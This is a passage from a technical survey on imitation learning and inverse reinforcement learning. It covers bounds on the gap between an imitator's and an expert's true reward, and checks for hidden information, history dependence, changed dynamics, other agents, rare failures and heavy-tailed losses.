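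The expert's policy is within Δ of the recorded data. The learner picks the policy closest to that data, so its policy is also within Δ. Under any reward in the class, the learner's return is therefore at most Δ below the recorded average, which is at most Δ below the expert's true return. If training also includes a bonus for random actions, as Ho and Ermon's method does, the bound gains a term proportional to the size of that bonus.

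For rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, Δ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Suppose the robot's three features can take any weights whose squares sum to at most 100, and people appear independently from step to step. The bound at 95 per cent confidence is then about 58 points with 1,000 demonstrations and 7.4 with 10,000. Without the third feature, the theorem would still hold for every reward in the class, but the class would no longer include the robot's true reward.

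The fast rates in the title refer to a different result, on the KL divergence between the expert's and imitator's distributions over whole episodes. This divergence can shrink in proportion to 1/n, but it approaches zero only if some reward in the class explains the expert's behaviour. The bound on the gap doesn't need that assumption. It also avoids the exponential growth of errors that Simchowitz and colleagues found, because this learner knows how the system responds to its actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran no experiments and write that practical tests are still needed.

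In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) obtain a fast rate of 1/K + 1/N for adversarial imitation itself, where K is the number of episodes of interaction and N is the number of demonstrations. However, their bound applies to a *regularised* gap, which includes penalties on the policy and on the inferred reward and can be much smaller than the true gap. For example, if scaling a reward by c multiplies the gap g by c but incurs a penalty of c², the largest penalised difference is g²/4, so a gap of 0.2 would appear as 0.01.

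A small class of rewards has the advantage that people can inspect it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses such a class for language models. It infers a reward from demonstrations, using named features and their interactions, which the practitioner chooses, and then uses that reward to rank candidate answers or train the model further. An interaction could represent a hazard like fast driving near people, but only if the practitioner included both speed and distance to people.

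### Inferred rewards that fit the data but miss the task

Even if the class contains a suitable reward, a method that infers one reward and then maximises it may select the wrong one. *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) gives an example in which an agent has to visit two places, each with probability at least one half, within five steps. To succeed, it must take a certain first action with probability between 0.50 and 0.70. The candidate rewards are weighted averages of a reward for the first place and a reward for the second. The one that best fits the demonstrations puts all its weight on the first place. A policy that maximises it always takes the same first action and reaches the second place less than a quarter of the time. An exact occupancy match would avoid this failure because it would reproduce how often the expert visits each place.

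In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) call a reward *task-aligned* if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one. Their remedy uses a set of candidate rewards under which the expert does well, though not necessarily best. For each candidate, the *regret* is the best achievable return minus the learner's return. The algorithm repeatedly searches for the candidate with the largest regret and trains the learner to reduce it. In the two-place example, lowering the required fit from its maximum of about 2.8 to below 1.1 admits enough other rewards for the learned policy to succeed.

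The guarantee requires at least one task-aligned reward in the set and a policy that does fairly well under every candidate. The developer also has to choose a threshold for how well a reward must fit. Zhou and Li suggest adjusting it according to the results, which requires some way to judge whether the learned policy is acceptable. The remedy also can't make up for a missing feature. If the candidate rewards use only the robot's first two features, the expert and the imitator earn the same under all of them.

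Zhou and Li tested the method in small mazes where the agent sees only the area in front of it and gets no reward until it reaches a target. With ten demonstrations, and in some tests only one, the method learned good policies from fewer steps of interaction than standard adversarial imitation. It also did better when the agent had to learn in three mazes different from the one in the demonstrations. On simulated robots, the main benefit was faster learning, with half as many training iterations needed for the same performance on HalfCheetah. In tests without further interaction, adding the method to an existing algorithm raised the average score over four runs from 81 to 93 on HalfCheetah and left it at 108 on Walker2d. These results favour the method, but faster learning isn't direct evidence that the older methods had inferred misaligned rewards.

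### Checks on a trained imitator

The discriminator from training is a weak test of the finished imitator because it was learning while the policy changed. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, it had one round of updates for every five rounds of policy updates. A better test is to freeze the imitator, record new episodes and train a fresh discriminator, preferably several with different designs. If a discriminator correctly classifies a fraction *a* of new pairs, half from each policy, the total variation is at least 2*a* − 1, apart from sampling error. For the delivery robot, even the best possible discriminator is only 59 per cent accurate, although the imitator loses 90 per cent of the expert's return.

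An accuracy near 50 per cent can therefore be misleading. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top game in which players hit a ball with a peg, reports a discriminator accuracy of 55 to 60 per cent alongside poor play, and 60 times more demonstrations did not help. If those figures hold on new data, they imply a total variation of at least 0.1 to 0.2, which is not a close match. In a probe, the discriminator correctly ranked positions by how close the peg was to the ball, but its outputs ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52, which would give the policy a weak training signal. The discriminator may also have relied on speed alone, because the expert's actions ranged over ±0.2 metres per second and the imitator's over ±1.0, so the cause remains unclear.

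If a newly trained discriminator has high accuracy on new data, this shows that the policies differ, but the difference may be harmless. Low accuracy shows only that this network, trained on this data, detected little difference. In the earlier example of a rare action with a 999-point penalty, the imitator loses the expert's whole return, but even an ideal discriminator would be right only 50.045 per cent of the time. Distinguishing that accuracy from guessing would take about 5 million test pairs.

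A developer can use held-out demonstrations to check whether the imitator has copied chance features of its training data. These should be complete episodes, because neighbouring steps from one episode are too similar to count as new data. If the imitator is clearly closer to the training demonstrations than to the held-out ones, the distance measured in training was too optimistic. The developer can also train a discriminator to separate two groups of expert episodes. Its score on further episodes shows what distance to expect from a perfect match, given the sample size. Like any demonstrations, though, held-out ones don't show how much reward the imitator would lose by taking actions that the expert avoids.

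The developer can add a feature for each known hazard and compare how often it occurs for the expert and the imitator. In the rare-action example, 10,000 steps contain the action about once for the expert and ten times for the imitator, so this comparison needs far less data than a test of overall accuracy. If the developer knows how many points each occurrence loses, they can convert the difference in frequency into points. Finding no cases is less conclusive, because the imitator may take the action too rarely to show up in the test. The comparison also can't cover hazards that nobody listed or that depend on something the log doesn't record.

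## Checking for hidden information, history, changed dynamics and other agents

Even a perfect match on the recorded state-action pairs can leave a gap in true reward if the reward depends on something the log omits, such as information only the expert sees or choices made earlier in the episode. If the imitator acts in a different environment from the expert, an exact match may be impossible. If other people or programs react to the imitator, a match may end when one of them does something new.

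### Hidden information

Suppose at each step the expert sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and earns 1 point for choosing the action with the same number. The log records only the actions. The imitator can't see the bit, so it chooses each action half the time. The recorded occupancy is 0.5 for each action under both policies, but the expert earns 1 point per step and the imitator earns 0.5 on average. Over 100 steps, the expected gap is 50 points.

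Adding the bit to the log reveals the difference. The expert then uses only the two pairs in which bit and action agree, while the imitator spreads its steps evenly over all four. The total variation is 0.5, and the bound of 100 × 1 × 0.5 = 50 equals the true gap. If the bit was among the imitator's inputs and the developers left it out of the log, they can retrain the imitator on complete records to close the gap. If the imitator can't see the bit when it acts, no policy can earn it more than 0.5 per step on average.

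In many tasks the imitator could find out what the expert already knows, but the demonstrations don't show how. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fruit-picking robot. People judge ripeness partly by touch, while the robot has only a camera. The robot could turn a fruit to see the other side when it's unsure, but human pickers don't need to do this, so no demonstration includes it.

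Their main example has two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. Opening the gold door earns 10 points, opening the tiger door loses 100, and listening for the tiger loses 1. The expert knows where the gold is, so it opens the right door without listening. Across the demonstrations it opens each door about equally often. An imitator that copies these frequencies without knowing where the gold is earns (10 − 100)/2 = −45 points on average, ignoring discounting. One that listens first earns 10 − 1 = 9 if listening always identifies the right door. If listening is right only 85 per cent of the time, opening a door after a single listen earns −7.5 on average. It is then better to keep listening until the signals favour one door over the other by three, which earns about 5 on average.

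Occupancy distance ranks these imitators in the wrong order. If every episode lasts three steps, including any idle steps at the end, the total variation distance from the expert is 0.17 for the imitator that guesses and 0.67 for the one that listens with perfect hearing, because the listener spends two of its three steps on state-action pairs that the expert never visits.

Vuorio and colleagues propose a method that first infers a reward function from the demonstrations, allowing for the hidden condition that the expert could see. The developer then supplies an estimate of the reward in states where the agent gathers information, such as by listening. It then trains a policy that weighs the reward lost by gathering information against the risk of acting without it. The researchers stress that the developer's estimate is essential because expert data don't show which states are safe to explore.

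In the two-door task, the agent listened longer and found the gold more often as the assumed reward for listening rose towards the reward for gold. When the two rewards were equal, it listened forever. A second experiment tested the first stage with an expert that often took a worse route because a better one was closed. The demonstrations didn't include which routes were open. A learner that ignored this inferred the wrong reward, but one that worked out which routes were open from each demonstration learned a policy as good as one trained on the true reward.

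The third experiment put the two doors in a maze that the agent saw as an image. With a suitable assumed reward for listening, the agent did about as well as one trained on a hand-written reward. Without the assumed reward, it began by choosing a door at random. These results are encouraging, but the researchers specified in advance which states were for exploring and supplied the exact probabilities for inferring the hidden condition. A developer would usually have to estimate both.

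One sign of hidden information is that the same recorded action works better for the expert than for the imitator. For example, the expert always finds gold when it opens the left door, but the imitator finds gold there only half the time. If both act in the same environment and the record is complete, each state-action pair should lead to each next state equally often for both policies. A developer can test this by training a model to predict the next state from the recorded state and action, then checking whether its predictions improve when the input also includes which policy was acting.

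The test misses information that affects only the reward, like the random bit. For such cases, the developer has to list everything the expert can perceive and compare it with the imitator's inputs. The developer can then give the imitator the missing input or restrict the expert to the imitator's inputs during the demonstrations. In the tiger example, a restricted expert wouldn't know where the tiger was, so it would have to listen too.

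### History

The reward can also depend on what a policy did earlier. Suppose an episode has two steps, and a policy chooses heads or tails at each. The expert flips a coin at the first step and repeats the result at the second, while the imitator flips a coin at each step. A policy earns 1 point at the end only if its two choices agree. Both policies choose heads half the time at each step, so their occupancy measures are equal, even when measured separately for each step. But the expert always earns 1 point, while the imitator earns 0.5 on average.

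If the state at the second step includes the first choice, the reward again depends only on the state and action. The expert uses two of the four possible state-action pairs at the second step, and the imitator uses all four. The total variation is 0.5 at that step and 0.25 on average over the episode, so the bound is 2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the true gap.

Pooling demonstrations from several experts can create the same problem. Suppose one doctor always prescribes drug A for two days and another always prescribes drug B, and the treatment works only if the patient takes the same drug on both days. If the records don't identify the doctor, the pooled records look like those of the coin-flipping expert. An imitator that matches the daily frequencies of the two drugs may switch half of its patients to the other drug on the second day.

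A policy with memory is not a problem in itself. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for any discounted problem and any policy that remembers earlier steps of the episode, some policy without memory has the same occupancy measure. They construct the memoryless policy with the same division as Syed and colleagues. It earns the same expected return as the original policy if the reward depends only on the current state and action. The result covers data pooled from several experts, because choosing one expert at random for each episode is a policy with memory. It doesn't cover a policy that carries memory from one episode to the next, because its occupancy measure isn't fixed.

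Laroche and colleagues illustrate the limits of the result with a policy that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then ends the episode. For example, one machine stirs a mixture for nine steps and pours it on the tenth, while a memoryless version pours with probability 0.1 at every step and otherwise stirs. Ignoring discounting, both machines stir nine times and pour once on average. But only about 4 per cent of the memoryless machine's episodes last exactly ten steps, while 10 per cent end at the first step and 12 per cent last more than 20. The machines do equally well on average if each stir earns a fixed reward. But if the mixture is usable only after exactly nine stirs, the original machine always succeeds and the memoryless one succeeds about 4 per cent of the time.

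To check for this problem, a developer can test whether the expert's earlier actions help to predict its next one once the current state is known. In the coin example, knowing the first choice raises the accuracy of predicting the second from 50 to 100 per cent. The developer can also train a discriminator on whole episodes. The best one would be 75 per cent accurate at telling the two coin-flipping policies apart, while one given only single steps would do no better than guessing.

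Such a difference matters only if the reward depends on the order of events, which the developer has to judge from the task. If it does, the state should include the relevant part of the past, such as the previous prescription or the number of stirs so far, and the imitator needs access to it too. Including the whole history is usually impractical, because even two actions over 20 steps give about a million possible action sequences, and few would appear in the data more than once.

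### Changed dynamics

Demonstrations sometimes come from a different machine. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, give the example of an autonomous car that learns from demonstrations on a car with different technical characteristics. The same action can then lead to different states. They argue that this makes it impossible to match the expert's state-action occupancy. A match would require the imitator to choose actions with the expert's probabilities in every state the expert visits. But under different dynamics, those same choices lead to different states, so the state frequencies no longer agree. (There are exceptions, for instance if the dynamics differ only for actions the expert never takes.)

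A developer might therefore match only the expert's state frequencies and let the actions differ. This can fail. In the paper's three-state example, one action leads from the start to a good state that earns 1 point per step forever, and the other leads to a bad state that loses 1 point per step forever. The expert always chooses the good action. Suppose one of the two machines slips 5 per cent of the time, so that the good action leads to the bad state. The table gives the returns for γ = 0.99.

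| Machine that slips | Expert's return | Imitator copies the expert's actions | Imitator matches the expert's state occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's | 89.1 | 99 | 89.1 |
| The imitator's | 99 | 89.1 | Impossible |

If the expert's machine slips, the imitator can match the state frequencies only by deliberately choosing the bad action 5 per cent of the time. It then earns as much as the expert but 9.9 points less than it could. If the imitator's machine slips, no policy can match the expert, and even the best one earns 9.9 points less.

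Viano and colleagues give a test for whether a match on states exists when the imitator's dynamics are known. They write the balance of visits that Syed and colleagues used as linear equations in the imitator's action probabilities, which must also sum to one in each state. The equations have a solution if adding the right-hand side to the coefficient matrix as an extra column doesn't raise its rank. However, the test allows negative probabilities. In the second row of the table, the equations have a solution, but it gives the good action a probability of 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 and the bad one about −0.05. A linear program that also forbids negative values gives the right answer.

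When a match on states exists and the reward depends only on the state, the paper bounds the loss from using demonstrations from the other machine instead of the imitator's own:

loss ≤ γ × R_max × D / (1 − γ)².

D is the difference between the two machines' next-state probabilities, summed over next states, at the state and action where that sum is largest. In the first row of the table, D is 0.1 and the bound is 990, a hundred times the true loss of 9.9. Every return in this example lies between −99 and 99, so the bound is uninformative. D would have to be about 0.0001 for the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 1 point. The researchers describe the bound as tight, but in their example the loss has one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ) than the bound.

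Their remedy is to train the imitator against an opponent that occasionally takes control and chooses the worst action. In the example, an opponent that acts 5 per cent of the time accounts for all the expert's visits to the bad state, so the imitator learns to choose the good action every time. The researchers tested the method on five grid tasks in which the two environments had different amounts of random movement. The standard method earned less reward as the difference grew, while the robust one stayed closer to the performance of a policy trained on the true reward. The robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one when the expert's environment had little noise. The main comparisons use the best-performing opponent strength for each task. A developer couldn't identify that strength directly without the true reward, so the researchers suggest setting it from a rough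 estimate of D.

To detect changed dynamics, a developer can put the imitator's machine into recorded states, repeat the recorded actions and compare the results with the recorded ones. Different results could also be a sign of hidden information, as with the two doors. To tell the two apart, the developer can let the expert operate the imitator's machine. If the expert gets its usual results, the dynamics are probably the same and the expert knows something that isn't in the log. If it doesn't, the machine has changed, and new demonstrations on it solve the problem.

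### Other agents

Other agents can change the imitator's environment by changing their own behaviour. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a navigation app that learns to recommend routes to many drivers by imitating an earlier version. If every driver follows the recommendations, the drivers together act like a single policy, and an exact occupancy match gives each of them the same expected return as under the earlier version. But a busy driver who gets a long route may ignore it, and the new app may respond to this differently from the old one.

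Game theorists call a set of policies a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can earn more by changing only their own policy. The *Nash gap* measures how far a set of policies is from one:

The Nash gap is the most that any single player could increase its return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

This quantity is also called *exploitability*. It differs from the true-reward gap, which compares the learned policies with the experts' when no agent deviates from them.

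*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows when an exact match is enough. If the experts are in a Nash equilibrium and visit every state, matching their state-action occupancy reproduces their policies everywhere, so the Nash gap is zero. If the experts leave some states unvisited, the only guarantee from an exact match is the trivial bound, which is 2T for rewards between −1 and 1. Matching only state frequencies isn't enough, even if the experts visit every state. In a two-player example, the experts earn 2/3 of a point per step, while imitators with the same state frequencies lose 1 point per step. For γ = 0.99, the Nash gap is at least 167 out of a possible 200.

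The unvisited states matter because one player can lead the others into them. In a game from Tang and colleagues, two players share the same reward and an app recommends an action to each. Both the expert app and its imitator recommend action 1 to both players at the start, which leads to a path where they earn nothing. If player 1 takes action 2 instead, the game reaches a junction the players never reach by following either app. From there, player 1 can reach a path worth 1 point per step by taking action 2 again, but only if player 2 takes action 1. Player 1 can therefore reach this path alone under the imitator, which recommends action 1 at the junction, but not under the expert, which would recommend action 3 to both players.

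In an episode of 100 steps, player 1 gains 98 points by ignoring the imitator's recommendations and nothing by ignoring the expert's. The two apps have identical occupancy measures, and unlimited demonstrations would not reveal the difference. Player 2 also gains here, but in a competitive game player 1's deviation could hurt player 2. Tang and colleagues use the term *regret gap* for the difference between what players can gain by deviating from the imitator's recommendations and what they can gain by deviating from the expert's. With a single agent, the regret gap equals the true-reward gap, because the best possible return is the same for both policies and cancels out.

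Small errors can also be serious in states that the experts visit only rarely. Let ε be the average action error on the experts' states and β the smallest share of steps that the experts spend in any state. Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap for cloning can be as large as a constant times εHT/β, where H is the recoverability constant with other players' deviations included. A state that takes up one step in 1,000 can therefore multiply the bound by 1,000. Occupancy matching has the same worst case, so it loses the advantage over cloning that it has in single-agent problems.

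They give two algorithms that remove the factor 1/β. One gives more weight to errors in states that a deviating player would often reach, and requires the experts to visit every state. The other queries an expert in the states reached after each deviation. As written, both go through every possible deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. They leave practical versions to future work. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) likewise shows that learning without queries unavoidably depends on how well the data cover deviations.

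The problem becomes much easier if each expert's policy is the best choice whatever the other players do. Bergerault and colleagues prove that the Nash gap is then at most 2nεT², where n is the number of players and ε is now the largest error in any player's policy, measured as the sum of absolute differences in action probabilities. With two players and T = 100, this bound guarantees a Nash gap of at most 1 point only if ε is at most 0.000025. In general games, even calculating the smallest Nash gap consistent with a given occupancy error is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no fast general algorithm is known.

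Hidden information and other agents can also cause problems together. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) studies very large populations exposed to shared random shocks, as in financial markets. The experts react to the whole population's distribution. In three simulated environments, imitators that saw only their own state failed to reproduce the equilibrium, so they needed the population's distribution as an input. The paper's occupancy measure also compares experts and imitators separately for each sequence of shocks. Averaging over the shocks first could hide differences between them, just as leaving out the random bit does.

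Lambrecht and Laurière also find that a good return for one imitator among experts is easier to guarantee than equilibrium in a whole population of imitators. Their bound on exploitability grows exponentially with T for cloning, but only as T² for occupancy matching.

This matters only if the other agents can adapt. If they can, a developer can freeze the learned policies, train one player at a time against them and measure how much that player gains. This test requires the player's own reward, which may be easier to specify than the expert's; most drivers, for example, want a short journey. Any gain is a lower bound on the Nash gap, since a better-trained player might gain more. The developer can also record which states the deviating player reaches and ask the expert what to do in those the demonstrations don't cover.

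## Testing an imitator when the true reward is unknown

A developer who can't write down the true reward can still consider the rewards it might be, calculate the imitator's loss under each, and report a number that few of the losses exceed. That number depends on which rewards the developer considers and how plausible each one is. For rare disasters, the developer also needs to know how often the imitator fails.

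### The worst-case feature-count bound

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. Some such limit is necessary, because scaling up the reward also scales up the gap. The gap is then the sum, over features, of the weight times the difference between the expert's and the imitator's expected totals. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the least favourable weights put everything on the feature with the largest difference. Therefore

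gap ≤ the largest difference in any one feature's expected total.

For the delivery robot, the largest difference is the imitator's 9 fast steps near people. Each step loses 10 points, so the bound is 90 in the robot's own points, which again equals the true gap.

The bound is less useful when a harmless difference is larger than a harmful one. Brown and Niekum simulated a car that drives faster than the surrounding traffic. The reward features record whether the car is hitting another car and which of five lanes it is in, two of which are the ground on either side of the road. In a single demonstration of 100 steps, the driver changed lanes at random and avoided every collision. The table compares three policies, with results averaged over 20 repetitions. The last column uses a second method, which samples rewards that fit the demonstration.

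| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Bound from sampled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound is highest for the only safe policy. That policy mostly stays in one lane, so its lane totals differ greatly from the demonstration's, and the bound allows for a reward that depends only on lanes. Such a reward would not explain why the demonstrator kept swerving around other cars.

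### Sampling rewards that fit the demonstrations

The second method takes that evidence into account. It starts with a model of the expert, in which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to

exp(c × Q(s,a)).

Here Q is the value, under a candidate reward, of taking an action and then following the best policy for that reward. c describes how reliable the expert is, from 0 for random actions to infinity for perfect ones. The candidate's *likelihood* is the product of these probabilities over all the demonstrated actions. Its *posterior* plausibility is proportional to the likelihood times its *prior*, which is its plausibility before anyone sees the demonstrations. This approach is called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

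The next step is to sample rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. The algorithm slightly changes the current weights and solves the task again to find the new action values. It always keeps a change that raises the posterior and sometimes keeps one that lowers it. In the grid experiments, Brown and Niekum made 10,000 such steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth after that, leaving 495 sampled rewards.

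For each sampled reward, the algorithm calculates the imitator's loss, which is the best achievable return minus the imitator's return. No expert can do better than the best policy, so an upper limit on this loss is also an upper limit on the true-reward gap. The algorithm then sorts the losses in ascending order and takes a high quantile. With 495 samples, the 95 per cent quantile is roughly the 471st loss. To allow for the limited number of samples, the algorithm uses the 478th, which is at least as high as the posterior's 95 per cent quantile with about 95 per cent confidence.

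The first percentage is the share of plausible rewards that the bound covers, and the second accounts only for the error from sampling a limited number of those rewards. Neither accounts for a mistake in the prior or in the model of the expert.

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grids of 81 cells, with eight types of terrain and moves that went sideways 30 per cent of the time. The sampled bound was often about four times tighter than the feature-count bound. They also compared it with a theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire. With one demonstration, the sampled bound was 0.94 and the theoretical bound was 142.6. With nine, they were 0.13 and 47.5. The theoretical bound would reach 0.94 only with 23,146 demonstrations.

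This second comparison is less impressive than it looks, because no policy can lose more than 10 points with the weights and discount factor in the experiment. The theoretical bound was therefore uninformative even with nine demonstrations. But the sampled bound was informative, and it was at least as large as the true loss in 98 per cent of the grids.

That success rate depends on c. When the demonstrator took a random action 20 per cent of the time, values of c from just above 1 up to 10 gave reliable bounds. At c = 50 the bound was often below the true loss, because the method treated the random actions as deliberate. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't compare the bound with the true loss on their own task. The method is also slow, because it has to solve the task again for every candidate reward.

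### Adding preferences between trajectories

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid solving the task repeatedly by asking which of two recorded trajectories is better. Their method, Bayesian REX, assumes that the probability of preferring trajectory j to trajectory i is

exp(βRⱼ) / [exp(βRᵢ) + exp(βRⱼ)],

where R is a trajectory's total reward under the candidate and β describes how reliable the preferences are. If β = 1 and trajectory j earns 2 points more, the model predicts a preference for j about 88 per cent of the time.

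To apply this to video games, the researchers first train a neural network to summarise each screen as 64 features. They then freeze the network and treat the reward as a weighted sum of those features. They calculate each trajectory's feature totals once, and can then test a new set of weights with a few multiplications. Using the 66 pairs from 12 ranked demonstrations, a laptop sampled 100,000 rewards in about five minutes. The older method would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor to produce a single sample.

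Multiplying a policy's feature totals by each sampled set of weights gives a distribution of possible returns. Brown and colleagues use the 5th percentile of this distribution as a lower limit on the policy's return. A developer could instead multiply the weights by the difference between the expert's and the imitator's totals and use the 95th percentile of the results as an upper limit on the gap.

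One test in the game Beam Rider compared four partly trained players with a policy that did nothing and scored zero. The inactive policy survived for almost 100,000 steps, and its average predicted return was 102.5, higher than the best player's 57.6. Ranking by the average would therefore have favoured the inactive policy, but the 5th percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, far below the best player's 31.5.

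The lower limit was less reliable in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The table shows the limit before and after the researchers added two more ranked trajectories.

| Policy | True score | Lower limit before | Lower limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest partly trained player | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best partly trained player | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401.0 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
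| Never releases the ball | 0.0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

Before the change, the inactive policy had a higher limit than the weakest player, and the policy that was by far the best had the lowest limit. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about play that reached the upper bricks. The two new trajectories, one from the best policy ranked above all the others and one from the inactive policy ranked below them, corrected both errors. A developer could do the same, but only after finding the policies whose limits are wrong.

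Preferences are also not always more informative. The older method did significantly better than Bayesian REX in small grids with more than five optimal demonstrations, while Bayesian REX did better with ranked, imperfect demonstrations.

### How the prior determines the loss from unseen actions

Both methods depend heavily on the prior when the imitator does something absent from the data. In the earlier example with c = 1, 5,000 steps without action b make a loss below about 7.4 points unlikely but barely distinguish a loss of 15 from a loss of 1,000.

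If the prior is uniform over losses from 0 to 20, the 95 per cent quantile of the loss is about 19.5. An imitator that takes b 0.1 times per episode then has a bound of 1.9 points. If the prior extends to 1,000, the quantile is about 950 and the bound is 95 points. Both calculations use the same demonstrations, imitator and model of the expert.

Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior and leave the effect of other priors to future work. Requiring the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to 1 also limits the penalty on any feature. With this scaling, a bound of 0.13 means 0.13 points if the true weights' absolute values sum to 1, and 130 points if they sum to 1,000.

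In Bayesian REX, the likelihood depends only on differences between the feature totals of ranked trajectories. If a feature has the same total in all of them, its weight drops out of the likelihood, and only the prior and the limit on the overall size of the weights constrain it. If the network that computes the features never learned to represent a hazard, no choice of weights can penalise that hazard separately.

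Newer methods make the calculation faster but still need a prior. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample action values first and derive the reward from them, which is much easier than the reverse. They calculate the likelihood from the action values and apply the prior to the derived rewards. If no demonstration visits a state, its action values don't appear in the likelihood, so the data can affect them only through their links to the values of visited states.

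Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sampling with a neural network that estimates each action value and its uncertainty. Their method is the first Bayesian one of this kind to learn from raw pixels. The network learns to estimate uncertainty only where it has data, so they recommend adding states from other sources, such as runs of the imitator. Those runs provide the states the imitator visits, but not the reward it earns there.

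### Rare failures and the 3/n limit

For some hazards, a developer can recognise a failure and estimate how much harm it does without knowing the rest of the reward. The developer then needs to estimate how often the imitator fails. If the failure rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no run fails, setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

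Suppose a failure loses 10,000 points. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.001, so the expected loss could be as high as 10 points per run. Reducing this limit to 1 point takes 30,000 clean runs. If each run lasts ten minutes, that is 5,000 hours, or about seven months of nonstop testing on one robot. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit from 10 points to about 16.

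Regulators use the same rule for side effects that don't occur in a drug trial. The article *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If only 300 of a robot's 3,000 clean runs took place in rain, its failure rate in rain could be as high as 1 per cent, and its expected loss there as high as 100 points per run.

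*CORE-RL* (2026), a framework for testing policies without access to their internal workings, uses the exact version of this calculation, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. The common normal approximation is inaccurate for rare events and gives a margin of error of zero when no failures are observed. The exact interval is valid for any number of runs, but the runs must be independent and come from the same distribution. Running one route 3,000 times in an empty warehouse provides little evidence about other routes or a crowded warehouse.

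### Heavier tails than the expert's

An imitator can also have a small true-reward gap on average but do much worse than the expert in its worst episodes. Suppose the expert earns 100 points in every episode, while the imitator earns 100 points in 99 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest. The average gap is only 1 point.

In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) prove that two policies whose occupancy measures are within a Wasserstein distance δ of each other can still differ by δ/α or more in their average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes. The result applies to costs that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. For the worst 1 per cent of episodes, δ/α is 100 times δ.

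*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compared experts with imitators trained by Ho and Ermon's adversarial method on five simulated control tasks. In histograms of 250 episodes each for Hopper and Humanoid, the imitators' costs had heavier tails than the experts'. The table gives the average return in the worst tenth of 50 episodes, with the paper's costs converted to rewards. The paper's modified method, also called RAIL, adds a penalty for the worst episodes. Because the true cost isn't available in training, RAIL uses the discriminator's scores to determine which episodes are worst.

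| Task | Expert | Adversarial imitation | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

The standard imitator did worse than the expert on every task except Walker, and RAIL did better than the standard imitator on every task. The averages cover only five episodes each, the worst tenth of 50, so they are imprecise. They also don't show how much of the difference comes from a lower return across all episodes.

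Lacotte and colleagues used the same implementation of adversarial imitation and did not see such poor results. They found this unsurprising, because the simulated tasks are deterministic and only the policy's own randomness makes episodes differ. They therefore added noise to the tasks. When balancing a pole, the expert averaged 333 points and the standard imitator 296, a loss of 11 per cent. In the worst 30 per cent of episodes, the expert earned 294 and the imitator 109, a loss of 63 per cent. A method that matched the expert's tail as well as its average raised the imitator's average to 319 and its score in the worst episodes to 208. This is better evidence that average performance can hide a poor tail, because average and tail results are reported for the same policies.

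All these measurements used the true cost. A developer without it may still be able to score complete runs, for example by how much of a task the robot finishes. In that case, *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that uses a small number of runs to bound the whole distribution of scores. The developer chooses the confidence level and how tight the bound should be.

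### Carefulness as evidence of danger

Experts rarely demonstrate disasters, but they often slow down or take more care when one is possible. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, use this extra care to infer how bad the disaster would be. They test this on a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge. At each step the player chooses a direction and a level of care k. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and otherwise in a random direction, and each level of care reduces the reward for the move by the same amount.

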